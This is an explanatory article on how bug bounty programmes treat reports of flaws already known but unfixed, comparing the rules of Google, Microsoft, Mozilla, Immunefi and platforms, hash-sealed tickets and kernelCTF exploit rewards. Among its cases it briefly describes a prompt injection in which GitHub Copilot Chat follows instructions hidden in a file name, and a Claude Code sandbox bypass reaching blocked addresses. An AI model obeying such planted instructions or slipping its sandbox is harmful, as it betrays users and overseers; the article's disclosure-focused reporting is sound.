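# Paying bug bounties for known but unpatched flaws in AI systems

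## What is a known but unpatched flaw, and why is it usually not rewarded?

A bug bounty is a reward, usually money, that an organisation pays to an outsider who finds a security flaw in its software and reports it privately. Companies run bounty programmes because their own staff cannot find every flaw. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on the bounty platform HackerOne and found that each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of flaws in any one programme, so programmes benefit from attracting many researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI run bounty programmes for their AI products. Most programmes pay only for the first valid report of a flaw. Many also pay nothing if the company's own staff had already recorded it. Both rules usually apply even if nobody has fixed the flaw.

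*Accidental $70k Google Pixel Lock Screen Bypass* (xdavidhu, 2022) describes a flaw that let anyone holding a locked Google Pixel phone unlock it by inserting their own SIM card and resetting the card's PIN. Google's reward table offered up to $100,000 for a flaw like that. Google filed an internal bug within 37 minutes of the security researcher's report. On day 31, he learned from an automated email that another outside researcher had reported the same flaw first, which reduced his expected bounty to zero.

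In September, about three months after his report, he installed that month's security update and found that he could still unlock his phone. He demonstrated the flaw to Google engineers and told the company that he would publish in mid-October. Google moved its planned fix from December to November. It also told him that it had started work on the fix only because of his report, even though the report was a duplicate, and paid him $70,000 as an exception. Google had apparently mishandled the earlier report.

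### From report to fix

Most of the trouble comes from the delay between a report and a fix. Google's *Frequently asked questions* for bounty hunters describes the steps. A new report first goes to triage, where a security engineer tries to reproduce the problem and judges whether it matters for security. If it does, the engineer files a bug with the product team, and Google marks the report "accepted". A panel then usually decides on the reward within two or three weeks. The product team writes a fix on its own schedule, and the fix protects users only after Google releases it and they install it. So the panel can decide on the reward months before the flaw is gone.

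Many companies hand triage to an outside platform, which adds another place for a report to get stuck. *OpenAI API Logs*, by the security firm PromptArmor, describes a flaw that could let an attacker extract data from applications built on OpenAI's models. The platform Bugcrowd closed PromptArmor's report as "Not applicable" after four follow-ups, and OpenAI had not seen it. OpenAI confirmed the flaw and began work on a fix only after PromptArmor published its article.

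Researchers normally practice coordinated disclosure, which means they report a flaw privately to the developer and publish it only after a fix or an agreed deadline, often 90 days. Stanley (2026), who coordinates reports for several large open-source projects, writes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that those projects keep a report private for at most 90 days. Coordinated disclosure depends on goodwill and sometimes fails. The Record reported that the researcher Ammar Askar gave a GitHub security contact about one hour's notice before publishing a working attack on Microsoft's code editor. He said Microsoft had silently fixed an earlier flaw he had found and had not credited him.

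Private handling also means that a second researcher often cannot find out that the developer already knows about a flaw. Developers label important flaws with a CVE number, which identifies an entry in a shared public catalogue. OpenAI often reserves a number as soon as it confirms a flaw, but the entry stays non-public until disclosure, so other researchers cannot look it up.

Payment can also depend on the difference between a vulnerability and an exploit. A vulnerability is a mistake in the software, and an exploit is a working method of using that mistake to do something the developer meant to prevent. An exploit can take several weeks to build even if the vulnerability took only an afternoon to find, because taking control of a machine is much harder than crashing a program. In *Duplicates*, a page of advice to researchers, Google asks them to report flaws as early as possible, "even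 if they are not yet exploitable", and lets them add the rest later for a larger reward. Someone who reports a known vulnerability may therefore still be the first to submit an exploit for it.

### Five ways to be known and still open

A flaw counts as known if the developer had it on record before receiving the report. That covers some very different situations. Suppose a company offers customers a language model through an inference server, the program that loads a trained model and answers requests over the network. The company runs a copy of an open-source server that it did not write. Because of a flaw in the server, a request containing a specially made file name can return any file on the machine, including other customers' conversations. In June an outside researcher reports the flaw to the company, which replies that it already knew.

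One of the company's own engineers may have found the flaw in March and opened a ticket that nobody has picked up since. A researcher who reports the flaw in June can't see that ticket and has only the company's word that it exists. No outsider has received a bounty for the flaw, so paying the researcher would be the first payment. Google closes reports of flaws that its staff already found as "Won't fix", even if they are working on a fix, and uses "Duplicate" for flaws that another outsider has already reported. Companies are likely to tell researchers more often that they found a flaw first. The Decoder reports that Apple now uses AI from Anthropic and OpenAI to look for flaws, and that its latest updates contained five times as many fixes as usual.

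Another possibility is that a different outsider reported the file-name flaw in April. The company has then paid one bounty, or soon will, and must decide whether to pay a second. The Pixel case was of this kind, and so was a more recent one that ended worse for the researcher. *CVE-2026-28910* (2026), by the security firm Mysk, gives a dated timeline for a macOS flaw that let an attacker read private data from apps such as Notes and Messages. Mysk reported the flaw to Apple on 17 October 2025. Apple shipped macOS 26.1, 26.2 and 26.3 with the flaw still in place and fixed it on 24 March 2026. On 9 April, Apple told Mysk that the report had overlapped with an earlier one and that Apple had handled it as a duplicate. Mysk got public credit but no bounty.

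Mysk doubted this account. *No Bounty for Mysk*, by mjtsai, quotes the firm asking how likely it was that a flaw present in every earlier release would be independently reported twice, and whether Apple had known about it before October and left users exposed. There does seem to have been a second finder, since Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.4* credits Zhongquan Li alongside Mysk's two researchers, though it gives no date for Li's report. Apple's defence, if true, means it had a report of the flaw for at least 158 days before fixing it.

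Independent rediscovery of this kind is also more likely than it used to be. Lang (2026), an engineer at the Linux company Red Hat, wrote that separate groups using language models were reporting the same flaw while it was still under embargo.

Now suppose somebody described the file-name trick on a blog in May, the company read the post, and nobody has written a fix. Attackers can read the post too, so users are in more danger than in either case above. But the June report contains no secret, and the researcher may have copied the post. Something similar happened with Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. *Cursor 0day*, by the security firm Mindgard, disclosed that Cursor on Windows would run a malicious program placed in a project folder as soon as a developer opened the folder. Mindgard published before the flaw was fixed because it saw no sign that anyone planned to fix it. Cursor replied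 in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* that the flaw was outside its bounty programme because customers choose which projects they open, and admitted that it had been slow to respond to the researcher.

Mindgard's title uses the term "0day" (zero-day), which some people apply only to flaws the developer does not know about and others apply to any flaw without a patch. Cursor's flaw was a zero-day only in the second sense, because the developer knew about it.

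A fourth possibility is that the open-source project repaired the server in May and the company still runs April's version. The flaw is then an n-day (some programmes say 1-day), which is a flaw that has already been disclosed or patched but still works on the system under attack. The patch gap is the time between a fix appearing in the source project and its installation on the systems people use. During the gap, the only repair work left is installing the fix, but attackers can use the public fix to find the mistake. A report of an n-day might cite only an old version number, or it might include an exploit that took weeks to build, and there seems to be little reason to pay the same for both.

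Patch gaps can be short. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* covers a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that let traffic reach blocked internet addresses. Anthropic said that its own team had found the flaw, put a fix in the public source code on 27 March 2026 and shipped it to users on 31 March, a gap of four days. The researcher Aonan Guan filed his report on 3 April, and Anthropic marked it as a duplicate. Going by those dates, the current release was already safe and only people who had not updated were exposed, so this is a much weaker case for payment than the Pixel one. Guan mainly complained that Anthropic had issued no CVE number and had not mentioned the flaw in its release notes, so users had no way to learn that they had been at risk.

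Finally, the company may have reviewed the file-name flaw and decided not to fix it, perhaps because it trusts the few customers who can send requests. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, a notice from the security firm Tenable, describes a similar decision about an AI product. Tenable had found that GitHub's coding assistant would follow instructions placed in a file's name. The notice states that "A solution will not be released", because the vendor considers an existing trust setting sufficient and does not regard the matter as a security issue. Once a company has accepted a risk, another report of it won't change the code unless it shows that the harm is worse than the company assumed.

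Companies do not always apply the last category consistently. The Register, in an account carried by Slashdot, reported that Google's cloud programme refused a bounty to a researcher named O'Leary, saying the software was working as intended. Nearly three months later, Google still listed the case as "in progress (accepted)", so the ticket for fixing it was open even though the bounty panel had in effect decided there was no flaw.

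### Why only the first report earns money

The simplest reason is that a bounty pays for information, and a developer gains little from information it already has. Barlow (2025) explains in *Preventing the growing costs of repeat and duplicate bug bounty submissions* that duplicates earn nothing on the bounty platform Intigriti. A duplicate is a report of a flaw that someone has already found and that the developer is still fixing.

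Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* treats two reports as describing the same flaw if fixing one removes the need to fix the other. Ten similar mistakes deserve ten bounties if each needs its own repair, but a single faulty function that shows up on thirty pages deserves only one. Bugcrowd's slogan is "touch the code, pay the bug", meaning that if a report causes the developer to make a change, the developer should pay for it. The slogan helps define duplicates, but it can conflict with the first-reporter rule, as it did when the second Pixel report caused Google to change the code.

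Money and staff time are limited as well. Google receives around 200 reports a week. According to Tom's Hardware, the Linux kernel's private security list used to get two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day. Most of these are sound, but so many people are finding the same bugs with similar AI tools that the volunteers who sort the reports are overwhelmed. Apple limits how many reports a researcher may submit. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that the software company Nextcloud paused its programme in April. Nextcloud was complaining about worthless reports, not duplicates, but the same people have to read both, and rewarding duplicates would presumably bring in more duplicates.

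Paying for repeat reports would also reward copying, because a developer who receives two reports of the same flaw usually cannot tell whether the second person found it or heard about it. If every valid report of the file-name flaw earned $1,000, the first finder could ask nine friends to submit it too, and the group would collect $10,000 for one discovery. Honest researchers would not benefit, and the people who read reports would have to investigate how each person learned of the flaw.

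Paying only the first reporter also encourages researchers to report quickly. Maillart and colleagues describe an auction scheme, proposed by the security economist Andy Ozment, in which the reward for a flaw starts at R₀ and grows steadily at a rate ε, reaching R(t) = R₀ + εt after time t. A researcher who has found a flaw would like to wait for the reward to rise, but because only the first reporter collects, each day of waiting risks losing the whole sum to someone else. If later reporters could collect too, waiting would be much safer.

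### Why people object when the flaw is still open

These reasons are most persuasive when a fix is on its way to users. Critics of the rule worry first that users remain at risk while the flaw is open. A second report is evidence that more than one person can find the flaw, and the next person to find it may be a criminal. Repeated reports therefore give the developer information about the flaw's urgency that the first report did not.

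Critics also say that the second researcher did real work, as the programme invited people to do, and could not have known that a private ticket existed. Google tells researchers that they can lose days or weeks of work to someone who reported the same flaw a few minutes earlier, or in one case a few seconds. It suggests a separate scheme of research grants, which pay even if the researcher finds nothing. One commenter quoted by mjtsai goes further and asks Apple to reward the effort of securing its products even when a report is a duplicate, especially if the flaw is not yet public, because a duplicate can still help a developer understand the flaw.

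The remaining objection is that the first-reporter rule favours the developer. A company that has not fixed a reported flaw can receive any number of further reports of it for free, while each reporter keeps the flaw secret. Delaying a fix does not increase what the company pays in bounties. The company also decides whether a report is a duplicate, usually from records that nobody else can inspect. Researchers' main recourse is to publish the flaw or stop reporting to the company. After Apple refused the bounty, Mysk announced that it would no longer submit flaws to Apple's programme.

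## Which bounty programmes pay for known flaws, and how do they prove a flaw was known?

Most large programmes pay nothing to a second outsider who reports the same flaw, but they differ on flaws that only the company's own staff had recorded. Suppose a researcher reports a flaw that would normally earn $10,000, but one of the company's engineers opened a ticket about it 60 days earlier. The faulty code is a year old, no other outsider has reported the flaw, and nobody has written a fix. Depending on the programme's rules, the researcher could get anything from nothing to the full $10,000.

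### Programmes that pay at least something

In *Announcing the Windows Bounty Program* (2017), Microsoft offered at most 10% of its highest award to the first outsider who reported a flaw it had already found internally. The maximum was $1,500 for an attack that ran code through the Edge browser and $25,000 for a similar attack on Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running virtual machines. In April 2019 the company raised the share to 100%. Microsoft (2019) explained that it had paid only a tenth because such reports did not tell it about a new flaw, but that learning what outside researchers could discover was valuable.

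This seems like a good reason to pay the first outsider but a weak one to pay the fifth. A company's engineers have the source code and internal tools, so when they find a flaw, the company learns little about whether an attacker could find it. The first outside report shows that someone without that access can, and later reports add much less. Microsoft did not extend the 2019 change to second and later outsiders.

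Microsoft's current terms, last updated on 20 November 2026, are less clear than the 2019 announcement. In the FAQ on the same page, Microsoft states that the first eligible outside report of a flaw can still earn an award if the company knows about the flaw internally but has not released a fix. But its eligibility criteria require a flaw "not previously reported to, or otherwise known by, Microsoft", so a researcher who read only the criteria would expect no award. Microsoft probably follows the FAQ, which addresses this case directly and matches the 2019 policy. However, the company keeps sole discretion over awards, and it would be better if it corrected the criteria.

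Microsoft may also pay a "differential" to a second outsider whose report contains something new. For example, if the first report showed only that an attacker could crash a program, and the second showed how to take control of it, the second researcher would presumably get some or all of the difference in value between the two reports.

Immunefi, a bounty platform for blockchain projects, gives each project more discretion but limits when it can claim that a flaw was already known. It awards a badge to projects that meet certain standards. One of these, Known Issue Assurance, requires a project to either publish the flaws it knows about or file them privately on Immunefi as reports to itself. If the project has done neither, Immunefi treats an outsider's report of the flaw as valid and the project owes 100% of the reward. A project that filed the flaw in time can reject the report. One contest,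 Immunefi's *Audit Comp* for its own arbitration system, instead pays 25% of the reward for a known flaw that the project had not disclosed publicly.

### Programmes that usually pay nothing

Google's general programme is stricter. As of September 2025, Google said it might close a report without a reward if it had already found the flaw itself. A researcher who disagrees can reply on the closed report, and Google promises to consider the argument. Google describes such flaws as "already being worked on", so the researcher could argue that this doesn't cover a ticket left untouched for 60 days. But the researcher would have to know that the ticket was untouched, and Google doesn't offer to show it.

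GitLab, which makes software for managing code, has a similar procedure. According to GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, staff check whether anyone has already reported the flaw on HackerOne or opened an internal issue about it, and if so, they close the report as a duplicate. The platform Intigriti lets its clients do the same, but asks them to be fair to researchers and explain the decision.

Bugcrowd and HackerOne mostly advise the companies that use their platforms, and their advice depends on what the company did because of the report. Bugcrowd defines a duplicate broadly enough to include a flaw the company already knew about, which suggests no payment. But its slogan about paying whenever a finding leads to a code change suggests the full $10,000 if the report prompted the fix.

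HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards*, as of November 2026, contain no general rule on internally known flaws, but they do contain several rules about paying for the value a company received. For example, a company that runs someone else's software might have taken about a month to install a critical patch, but installs it within days because of an outside report. HackerOne says the company should pay for a critical flaw, because it may have avoided a break-in. HackerOne also says that a company should judge an attack that combines a new flaw with a known one by its overall impact, and that any top-tier programme would go back and reward whoever reported the known flaw.

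If a company followed the reasoning in the patch example, it would pay for the 60-day-old ticket whenever the report led to an earlier fix. But someone has to decide what the company would have done without the report, and only the company has the evidence. Google volunteered in the Pixel case that the duplicate had prompted its fix, but a company that wanted to save money could keep quiet.

The patch example concerns an n-day, and programmes differ on those too. Microsoft accepts reports of published flaws in other companies' software only once the patch has been out for 30 days, which gives its own teams a month to install it. The November 2026 version of Mozilla's *Client Bug Bounty Program* typically pays nothing for patch gaps in outside libraries that Mozilla updates on a regular schedule. Microsoft's approach seems better to me than a blanket refusal, since a fixed waiting period is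 easy to check from public dates and researchers can't profit by reporting a flaw before teams have had time to install the patch.

### How Mozilla changed its mind

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used to pay for most flaws it already knew about internally but now pays for few of them. It began cutting back in August 2020 because of flaws that lasted only a few days. When a programmer adds faulty code to Firefox, Mozilla's automated tests often catch it almost immediately, as do outsiders running similar tests on Nightly, Firefox's early test version. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates* argued that paying for obvious, short-lived flaws neither made Firefox safer nor encouraged people to build better testing tools.

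Mozilla therefore introduced a four-day grace period, starting when the faulty code entered the main repository. If staff found the flaw within that period, outsiders earned nothing for it. Mozilla said it would otherwise continue to pay for flaws its staff had also found, and pointed out that some programmes never did.

By April 2024, Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program* had a grace period of seven days. If staff found a bug during that period, Mozilla would not pay a bounty for it, even if they had not yet realised that the bug affected security. A flaw that nobody found in the first week became eligible.

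In March 2026, Mozilla reported in *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* that duplicate reports had recently increased and that some researchers had managed to race its internal tools. Mozilla wanted outsiders to do original research instead of repeating what its own processes already caught. It announced "an increased time window of seven days" for internal automated tools, although the window had been seven days since at least April 2024. Mozilla may have been comparing it with the original four days.

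Mozilla's rules of September 2026 exclude any client flaw that staff have already reported internally, unless work on the internal ticket has "stalled" and the outsider's report makes a fix possible. Under the 2020 and 2024 rules, an outsider could still earn the full bounty for a flaw that staff had also found, if staff found it ten months after the code arrived. The new rules also keep the seven-day reserve for Mozilla's automated tools.

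Mozilla does not define "stalled", though 60 days without progress on a serious browser flaw would probably count. The other condition, significant help, is harder to meet. Mozilla's example is an outside report with a reliable test case, meaning a file or page that triggers the flaw every time, when the internal bug has none. The exception does little about flaws that staff fully understand but have neglected to fix, because an outside report then adds nothing the engineers need. Mozilla could refuse to pay for such a report even if the internal ticket were a year old.

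Mozilla is more generous when two outsiders report the same flaw at nearly the same time. In April 2024 it split the bounty between people who reported within 72 hours of each other, and by September 2026 it had cut that window to 48 hours. Two equally good reports of a $10,000 flaw would earn $5,000 each. If one report is better, Mozilla splits the amount the worse report deserves and pays extra to the researcher who wrote the better one.

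Splitting the bounty limits the benefit of copying, because a researcher who asks a friend to report the same flaw only divides the same $10,000. But if an honest rival has also reported the flaw, the two friends could together collect two-thirds of the money instead of half.

### The same flaw under each rule

The table applies each rule to the $10,000 flaw in year-old code that staff recorded 60 days before the first outside report.

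| Rule and date | Payment | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, July 2017 | At most $1,000 | Nothing in the published rule |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | $10,000 under the FAQ | Microsoft could rely on its conflicting criteria |
| Google, general programme, September 2025 | $0 if Google closes the report | A successful request to reconsider |
| Mozilla, August 2020 | $10,000 | $0 if staff had found it within four days of the code's arrival |
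| Mozilla, April 2024 | $10,000 | $0 if staff had found it within seven days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | $0 | Up to $10,000 if the bug has stalled and the report enables the fix |
| Bugcrowd, undated advice | $0 or $10,000 | Whether the report caused the code change |
| HackerOne, November 2026 | The company decides | Evidence that the report brought the fix forward |
| Immunefi, badge standard, undated | $0 if the project disclosed or filed the flaw earlier | $10,000 if it did not |
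| Immunefi, arbitration contest, undated | $2,500 | $0 if the flaw was already public |

### The temptation to say "we already knew"

In most of these programmes, the researcher's payment depends on a ticket that only the company can see. A company that falsely claims it already knew about a flaw saves the difference between the full bounty and what it pays for internally known flaws. On a $10,000 bounty, it would save $10,000 in a programme that pays nothing for known flaws, $9,000 under Microsoft's 2017 rule and $7,500 in the Immunefi contest.

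Under Microsoft's current FAQ, the company saves nothing by falsely claiming that it already knew about an unfixed flaw, because the first outsider to report it gets the full award either way. Paying for known flaws therefore removes most of the need to prove that the company knew about them. A dishonest company could still invent an earlier outside reporter, but that is riskier, because a real earlier report would usually leave traces such as a payment or a public credit. Mysk, for example, could at least see that Apple had credited somebody else for the same macOS flaw.

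Companies also have a reason to be honest, because researchers talk to each other and a programme with a reputation for cheating would lose the people it depends on. A company can be wrong without lying, for example if a hurried engineer matches a report to an old ticket about a slightly different flaw. Outsiders can't easily tell lies, mistakes and correct claims apart, so they don't know how common false claims are.

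Using a bounty platform does not necessarily mean that an independent party checks whether a flaw was already known. Grafana Labs (2024), which makes monitoring software, wrote that staff at the platform Intigriti check that a report is in scope, reproducible and not a duplicate. Grafana Labs then decides for itself whether it already knew about the flaw internally, which is the question on which it has the strongest incentive to mislead.

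Appeals are often weak too. Microsoft allows one request for a re-review, within 30 days, and treats the result as final. Its terms limit any damages to $100. Rao tells researchers on the security platform Cantina that they will not see the original finding (*My finding was marked Duplicate and I disagree*). They can reopen the matter with new proof, such as a different root cause or attack path, but they have to show that their report differs from one they have never read.

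### Showing the record

The most obvious way to prove a flaw was known is to show the researcher the earlier report. HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports* explains that a company can add the second reporter to the original report, where they can read all the comments the first reporter sees, or just give them its number. HackerOne recommends linking the two reports "to ensure accountability", but leaves the choice to the company. Mozilla gives researchers full access to its internal discussions about the bugs they report.

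A record held by HackerOne is fairly good evidence that a company already knew of a flaw, because the company can't easily backdate it. A ticket in the company's own tracker is weaker evidence, because the company could have edited the text or the date. Tickets can also contain customer names or details of related flaws that the researcher hasn't found.

Companies can reduce the problem by disclosing what they know before a dispute starts. Intigriti suggests that clients give its staff a list of known flaws in advance. Bugcrowd's *Enabling and Sharing Known Issues* describes a feature that shows researchers which kinds of flaws a company already knows about in each product, so that they can look elsewhere and waste less effort. But a category and a product name are too vague to prove that the company knew about a particular flaw, and they give attackers some idea of where to look.

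Immunefi's system is stronger because the project has to file the flaw before the outsider does, on a platform it doesn't control. If the project rejects a report as known, it has to cite the number of its earlier submission, which Immunefi can check. A project that kept no record there has to pay the researcher in full, even if it already knew about the flaw. Immunefi's *Rules* also forbid projects from calling a report known or duplicate "without clear evidence", and Immunefi can remove projects that break them.

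If the two sides still disagree, Immunefi offers mediation and then legally binding arbitration, but researchers can use arbitration only if the project has agreed to it. Outsiders also can't check the results, because Immunefi's *Responsible Publication Policy* forbids researchers from publishing reports that a project closed as duplicate or known, whatever disclosure category the project chose. This ban is reasonable while a flaw is unfixed, but it also protects projects from criticism.

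### Sealing tickets with a hash

A company could prove the date of a ticket without giving the ticket to a platform. When it files the ticket, it would send the platform a hash, which is a short string of characters computed from the ticket's text. Anyone who has the text can recompute the hash, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from the hash or find a different text that produces the same one. Researchers in Google's kernelCTF contest already submit hashes of their exploits before they hand over the exploits.

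Suppose an engineer writes a ticket, t, describing a flaw on 3 April. The company picks a long random number, r, and computes c = H(r, t), where H is the hash function. It publishes c the same day in a public log that somebody else runs. On 2 June a researcher reports the same flaw. The company replies that it already knew and sends the researcher t and r. The researcher computes H(r, t). If the result matches the c logged on 3 April, the company must have had that exact text by that date.

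Tickets are often easy to guess, so without the random number an attacker could hash thousands of likely tickets and look for a match in the log. The outside log matters because a hash contains no date. A company that kept the list on its own website could add a hash in June and label it April.

The company also needs a reason to reveal its tickets honestly. The simplest approach is to copy Immunefi's rule and require full payment whenever the company can't reveal a matching ticket that predates the report. To protect customer names and other sensitive details, the company could hash each part of a ticket separately and reveal only the relevant parts.

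A large company might not want to publish a separate hash for every ticket, because outsiders could then count its unfixed flaws. It could instead pair up a day's hashes, hash each pair, and repeat this until one hash remained. Publishing that final hash commits the company to every ticket in the structure, which is called a Merkle tree. To prove that one ticket belongs to a group of n, the company reveals about log₂ n other hashes, or ten for a group of 1,024.

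All this proves when a text existed, but not that it described the flaw. An April ticket that reads "file loader may mishandle unusual names" could refer to a harmless error message or a way to steal every file on the machine. A reasonable test is whether a competent engineer could have found and fixed the flaw from the ticket alone. If the researcher's report supplied the missing explanation, the company had only a suspicion in April and should pay for what the report added.

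Even when a ticket is precise, people can disagree about whether two reports share a root cause. Suppose the April ticket describes the flaw in the server's download function, and the June report describes it in the upload function. If both functions call the same faulty check, one repair fixes both and the report is a duplicate. If each function has its own check, the researcher found a new flaw. Bugcrowd advises companies to count repairs to the underlying code rather than filters placed in front of it, since a company could otherwise block ten flaws with one filter and pay for only one.

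Hashing can't resolve such disputes, because somebody has to read the source code. An independent engineer could do it under a confidentiality agreement. HackerOne's cheaper compromise for flaws that recur throughout a system is to pay the first three reports in full and then offer one discretionary bonus for the rest.

The most serious weakness is that a dishonest company could commit to tickets in bulk. If its product has 2,000 source files and there are 25 common kinds of mistake, a short script could write 50,000 tickets, each claiming one kind of mistake in one file. The company could use a Merkle tree to hide them all behind a single published hash. When a researcher reported a flaw, the company could reveal whichever ticket matched and prove with only 16 hashes that it was in the tree.

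Requiring a working test case in each ticket would stop a company from using a script to invent 50,000 tickets, since a script can't easily produce working tests for flaws that mostly don't exist. But it would also disqualify genuine tickets about flaws that staff understand but have not yet reproduced. Alternatively, an auditor could choose tickets at random and ask the company to open them. If half the tickets were invented, an auditor who opened five would have only about a 3% chance of seeing no invented ones ((1/2)⁵ = 1/32). The auditor would need to know how many tickets the tree contained and would see real, unfixed flaws, so the company would have to trust the auditor with some of its most sensitive information.

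## How does Google pay for exploits of flaws that are already known?

Google's general bounty programme may pay nothing for a flaw that its own staff found first, but Google also runs contests that pay for working exploits of publicly known flaws. Most of these contests concern the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. Linux developers publish their fixes, so anyone can check when a fix appeared without relying on a company's private records.

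Google mainly wants these contests to produce evidence about exploits. A list of published flaws shows where programmers made mistakes, but it doesn't show which mistakes would let an attacker take over a machine or whether Google's defences would stop the attack. An exploit of a known flaw can show both about as well as an exploit of a new one. Packet Storm's *Google wants to make Linux kernel flaws harder to exploit* noted in August 2022 that Google's kernel programme put more emphasis on new exploits than on new vulnerabilities.

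### From kCTF to kernelCTF and v8CTF

In 2020, Google began paying bounties through kCTF, its open-source software for running capture-the-flag contests (CTFs). In these hacking competitions, the organiser hides a secret string, the flag, on a computer, and contestants prove they have broken in by producing it. kCTF uses containers, which keep programs apart while letting them share one kernel. Contestants start inside a container and have to escape from it. Google wanted outsiders to test Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), its cloud service for running containers, and the Linux kernel underneath it.

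In *Paying Leets and Sweets for Linux Kernel privescs and k8s escapes*, Vela (2021) announced that for three months Google would pay $31,337 for an exploit of a patched flaw and $50,337 for an exploit that used an unpatched flaw or a new technique. An exploit of a known, patched flaw therefore earned 62% of the top reward, or the full amount if it used a new technique.

Google raised the maximum to $91,337 in February 2022. By August, every flag had been captured through a flaw in the Linux kernel, according to a Google post quoted in Slashdot's *Google's New Bug Bounties Include Their Custom Linux Kernel's Experimental Security Mitigations*. Google then added machines with experimental mitigations, which make a whole type of flaw harder to exploit without repairing any particular flaw. SC Media's *Google ups Linux kernel vulnerability bounties* described two new $21,000 bonuses, one for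 attacking the latest kernel and one for defeating the mitigations, which together raised the maximum to $133,337.

In June 2023, Google moved kernel exploits into a separate contest, kernelCTF. Google's *kCTF VRP Setup* states that the older contest has not accepted kernel flaws since 14 June 2023, but that contest still pays people who escape from a container in some other way.

Later that year Google opened v8CTF, which covers V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. SecurityWeek's *Google Expands Bug Bounty Program With Chrome, Cloud CTF Events* reported that any valid exploit earns $10,000, whether or not the contestant found the underlying flaw. Someone who did find it can also collect the ordinary Chrome bounty. Chrome's programme pays for information about the flaw and v8CTF pays for the exploit, so Google doesn't need to pay less for exploits of known flaws. Help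 Net Security's *Exploit writers invited to probe Chrome’s V8 engine, Google Cloud’s KVM* reported that an exploit must run in under five minutes on average and succeed at least 80% of the time.

### What a kernelCTF exploit earns

kernelCTF has three targets. The LTS target runs a recent long-term-support version of Linux, which Google replaces every two to four weeks on average. The COS target runs Container-Optimized OS, the system that GKE uses. The mitigation target runs an older kernel with Google's experimental defences added.

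Google's rules from around the end of 2023, when the LTS target ran Linux 6.1, set these rewards for that target:

| Part of the reward | Amount | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Base | $21,337 | First submission for that kernel version |
| Stability bonus | $10,000 | The exploit works in at least 90% of runs |
| Reduced attack surface bonus | $20,000 | The exploit doesn't need user namespaces, a feature that gives ordinary users some administrator-like powers |
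| Zero-day bonus | $20,000 | No patch and no public disclosure at the time of submission |
| Maximum | $71,337 | All of the above |

An exploit of a known flaw can earn every part of the reward except the zero-day bonus, for a maximum of $51,337, or 72% of the maximum for a new flaw. An exploit that qualifies for neither of the other bonuses earns $21,337 if the flaw is known, or 52% of the $41,337 it would earn if the flaw were new. Using a known flaw therefore reduces the reward proportionally less for better exploits.

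Google pays $21,000 for an exploit of the COS target, or half that if the exploit relies on user namespaces or on a component called io_uring. If Google still pays $21,000 for bypassing the mitigations, as it did in 2022, then $20,000 of the $133,337 maximum is left for a new exploitation technique.

Later payments fit these prices. Hexacon's *An RbTree Family Drama* (2025) describes a zero-day exploit that worked on every kernelCTF target, including the hardened one, and earned about $82,000. An exploit that needed user namespaces would earn $51,337 on the LTS target with the stability and zero-day bonuses, $10,500 on COS and $21,000 for the mitigations, a total of $82,837. Nebusec's *From a Netfilter Bug to kernelCTF* (2026) reports a COS reward, given as $10,500 in the title and $10,050 in the text. The first figure matches the old lower rate, so the price of that target had probably not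 changed by spring 2026.

The rules also define a zero-day more narrowly than most people do. A flaw loses the zero-day bonus once anyone has disclosed it in any form, even if nobody has written a patch. A public crash report from Syzkaller, an automated kernel testing tool, counts as disclosure. The flaw remains eligible for all other rewards, so kernelCTF pays up to $51,337 for an exploit of a known, unpatched flaw. Most ordinary bounty programmes pay nothing to the second person who reports such a flaw.

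In its instructions for the older contest, Google said it was paying for these exploits to encourage research on flaws that are "still unfixed since they have not been shown to be exploitable". Kernel developers have far more crash reports than they can deal with, so a crash that looks harmless can go unfixed for a long time. A working exploit shows them that the flaw behind a crash should be fixed sooner.

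### How to claim a reward without revealing the flaw

Suppose a researcher named Ana finds a new kernel flaw and writes an exploit for the LTS target. On 1 March she runs it against Google's server and reads the flag. She can't get the flag without breaking in, so having it proves her exploit worked. In kCTF, each flag contains the time and a code that only Google can generate, and Google changes the flags frequently, so contestants can't invent a flag or reuse an old one.

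Ana then packs her exploit and its source code into one file, computes the file's SHA-256 hash, and sends Google the flag and the hash but no details of the flaw. This is the sealed-ticket idea from the previous section with the roles reversed, so the researcher is now the one proving what she had on a certain date. She doesn't need to add a random number, since nobody could guess an entire exploit. The hash stops her from swapping in a different exploit later. Without it, she could break in through one flaw, wait for somebody else's flaw to become public, and claim that one too. If another contestant exploited the same flaw, the hashes also show who was first.

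Google says it wants "to avoid learning about unfixed vulnerabilities". It doesn't explain why, but the advantages seem clear. A collection of working attacks on unpatched Linux systems would be very attractive to thieves, and other companies that depend on Linux might suspect Google of using the information to protect itself first.

Ana has to report the flaw to the kernel's private security list by 8 March, seven days after her first submission. Without this deadline, she could reserve her reward and leave the flaw open for months. She also has to make sure the patch credits her by name, with the email address she gave Google, because this links the anonymous hash to the person who reported the flaw. If she reports the details anywhere else, for example to the Pwn2Own contest, her entry no longer counts as a zero-day.

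Suppose a fix for the flaw Ana found appears in a public test release of the main kernel on 20 March. A second contestant, Ben, works out the flaw from the fix, writes his own exploit, and submits it on 22 March as an exploit of a known flaw. To keep Ben from taking the reward for Ana's discovery just because he submitted first, Google gives her seven days from the patch to complete her submission. Her claim of 1 March stands if she does so by 27 March; otherwise, Ben may get the money.

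At this point Ana gives Google the details of the flaw but not of the exploit. Google publishes a CVE, or she describes the flaw on a public security mailing list. Either way, users and Linux distributors learn that the patch fixes a security problem rather than an ordinary bug. An entry for an already patched flaw, like Ben's, starts at this step and skips the hash.

Finally, Ana submits the exploit and a written explanation to a public repository. Google recommends waiting 30 days after the flaw is disclosed so that people have time to install the patch. It processes entries only once those 30 days are over and the exploit is public. If the CVE entry appeared on 28 March, Ana would get paid no earlier than 27 April, whether she published on 29 March or 27 April. Publishing in June would delay her payment until June. She therefore has no financial reason to publish before the 30 days are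 over, but she does have one to publish soon afterwards.

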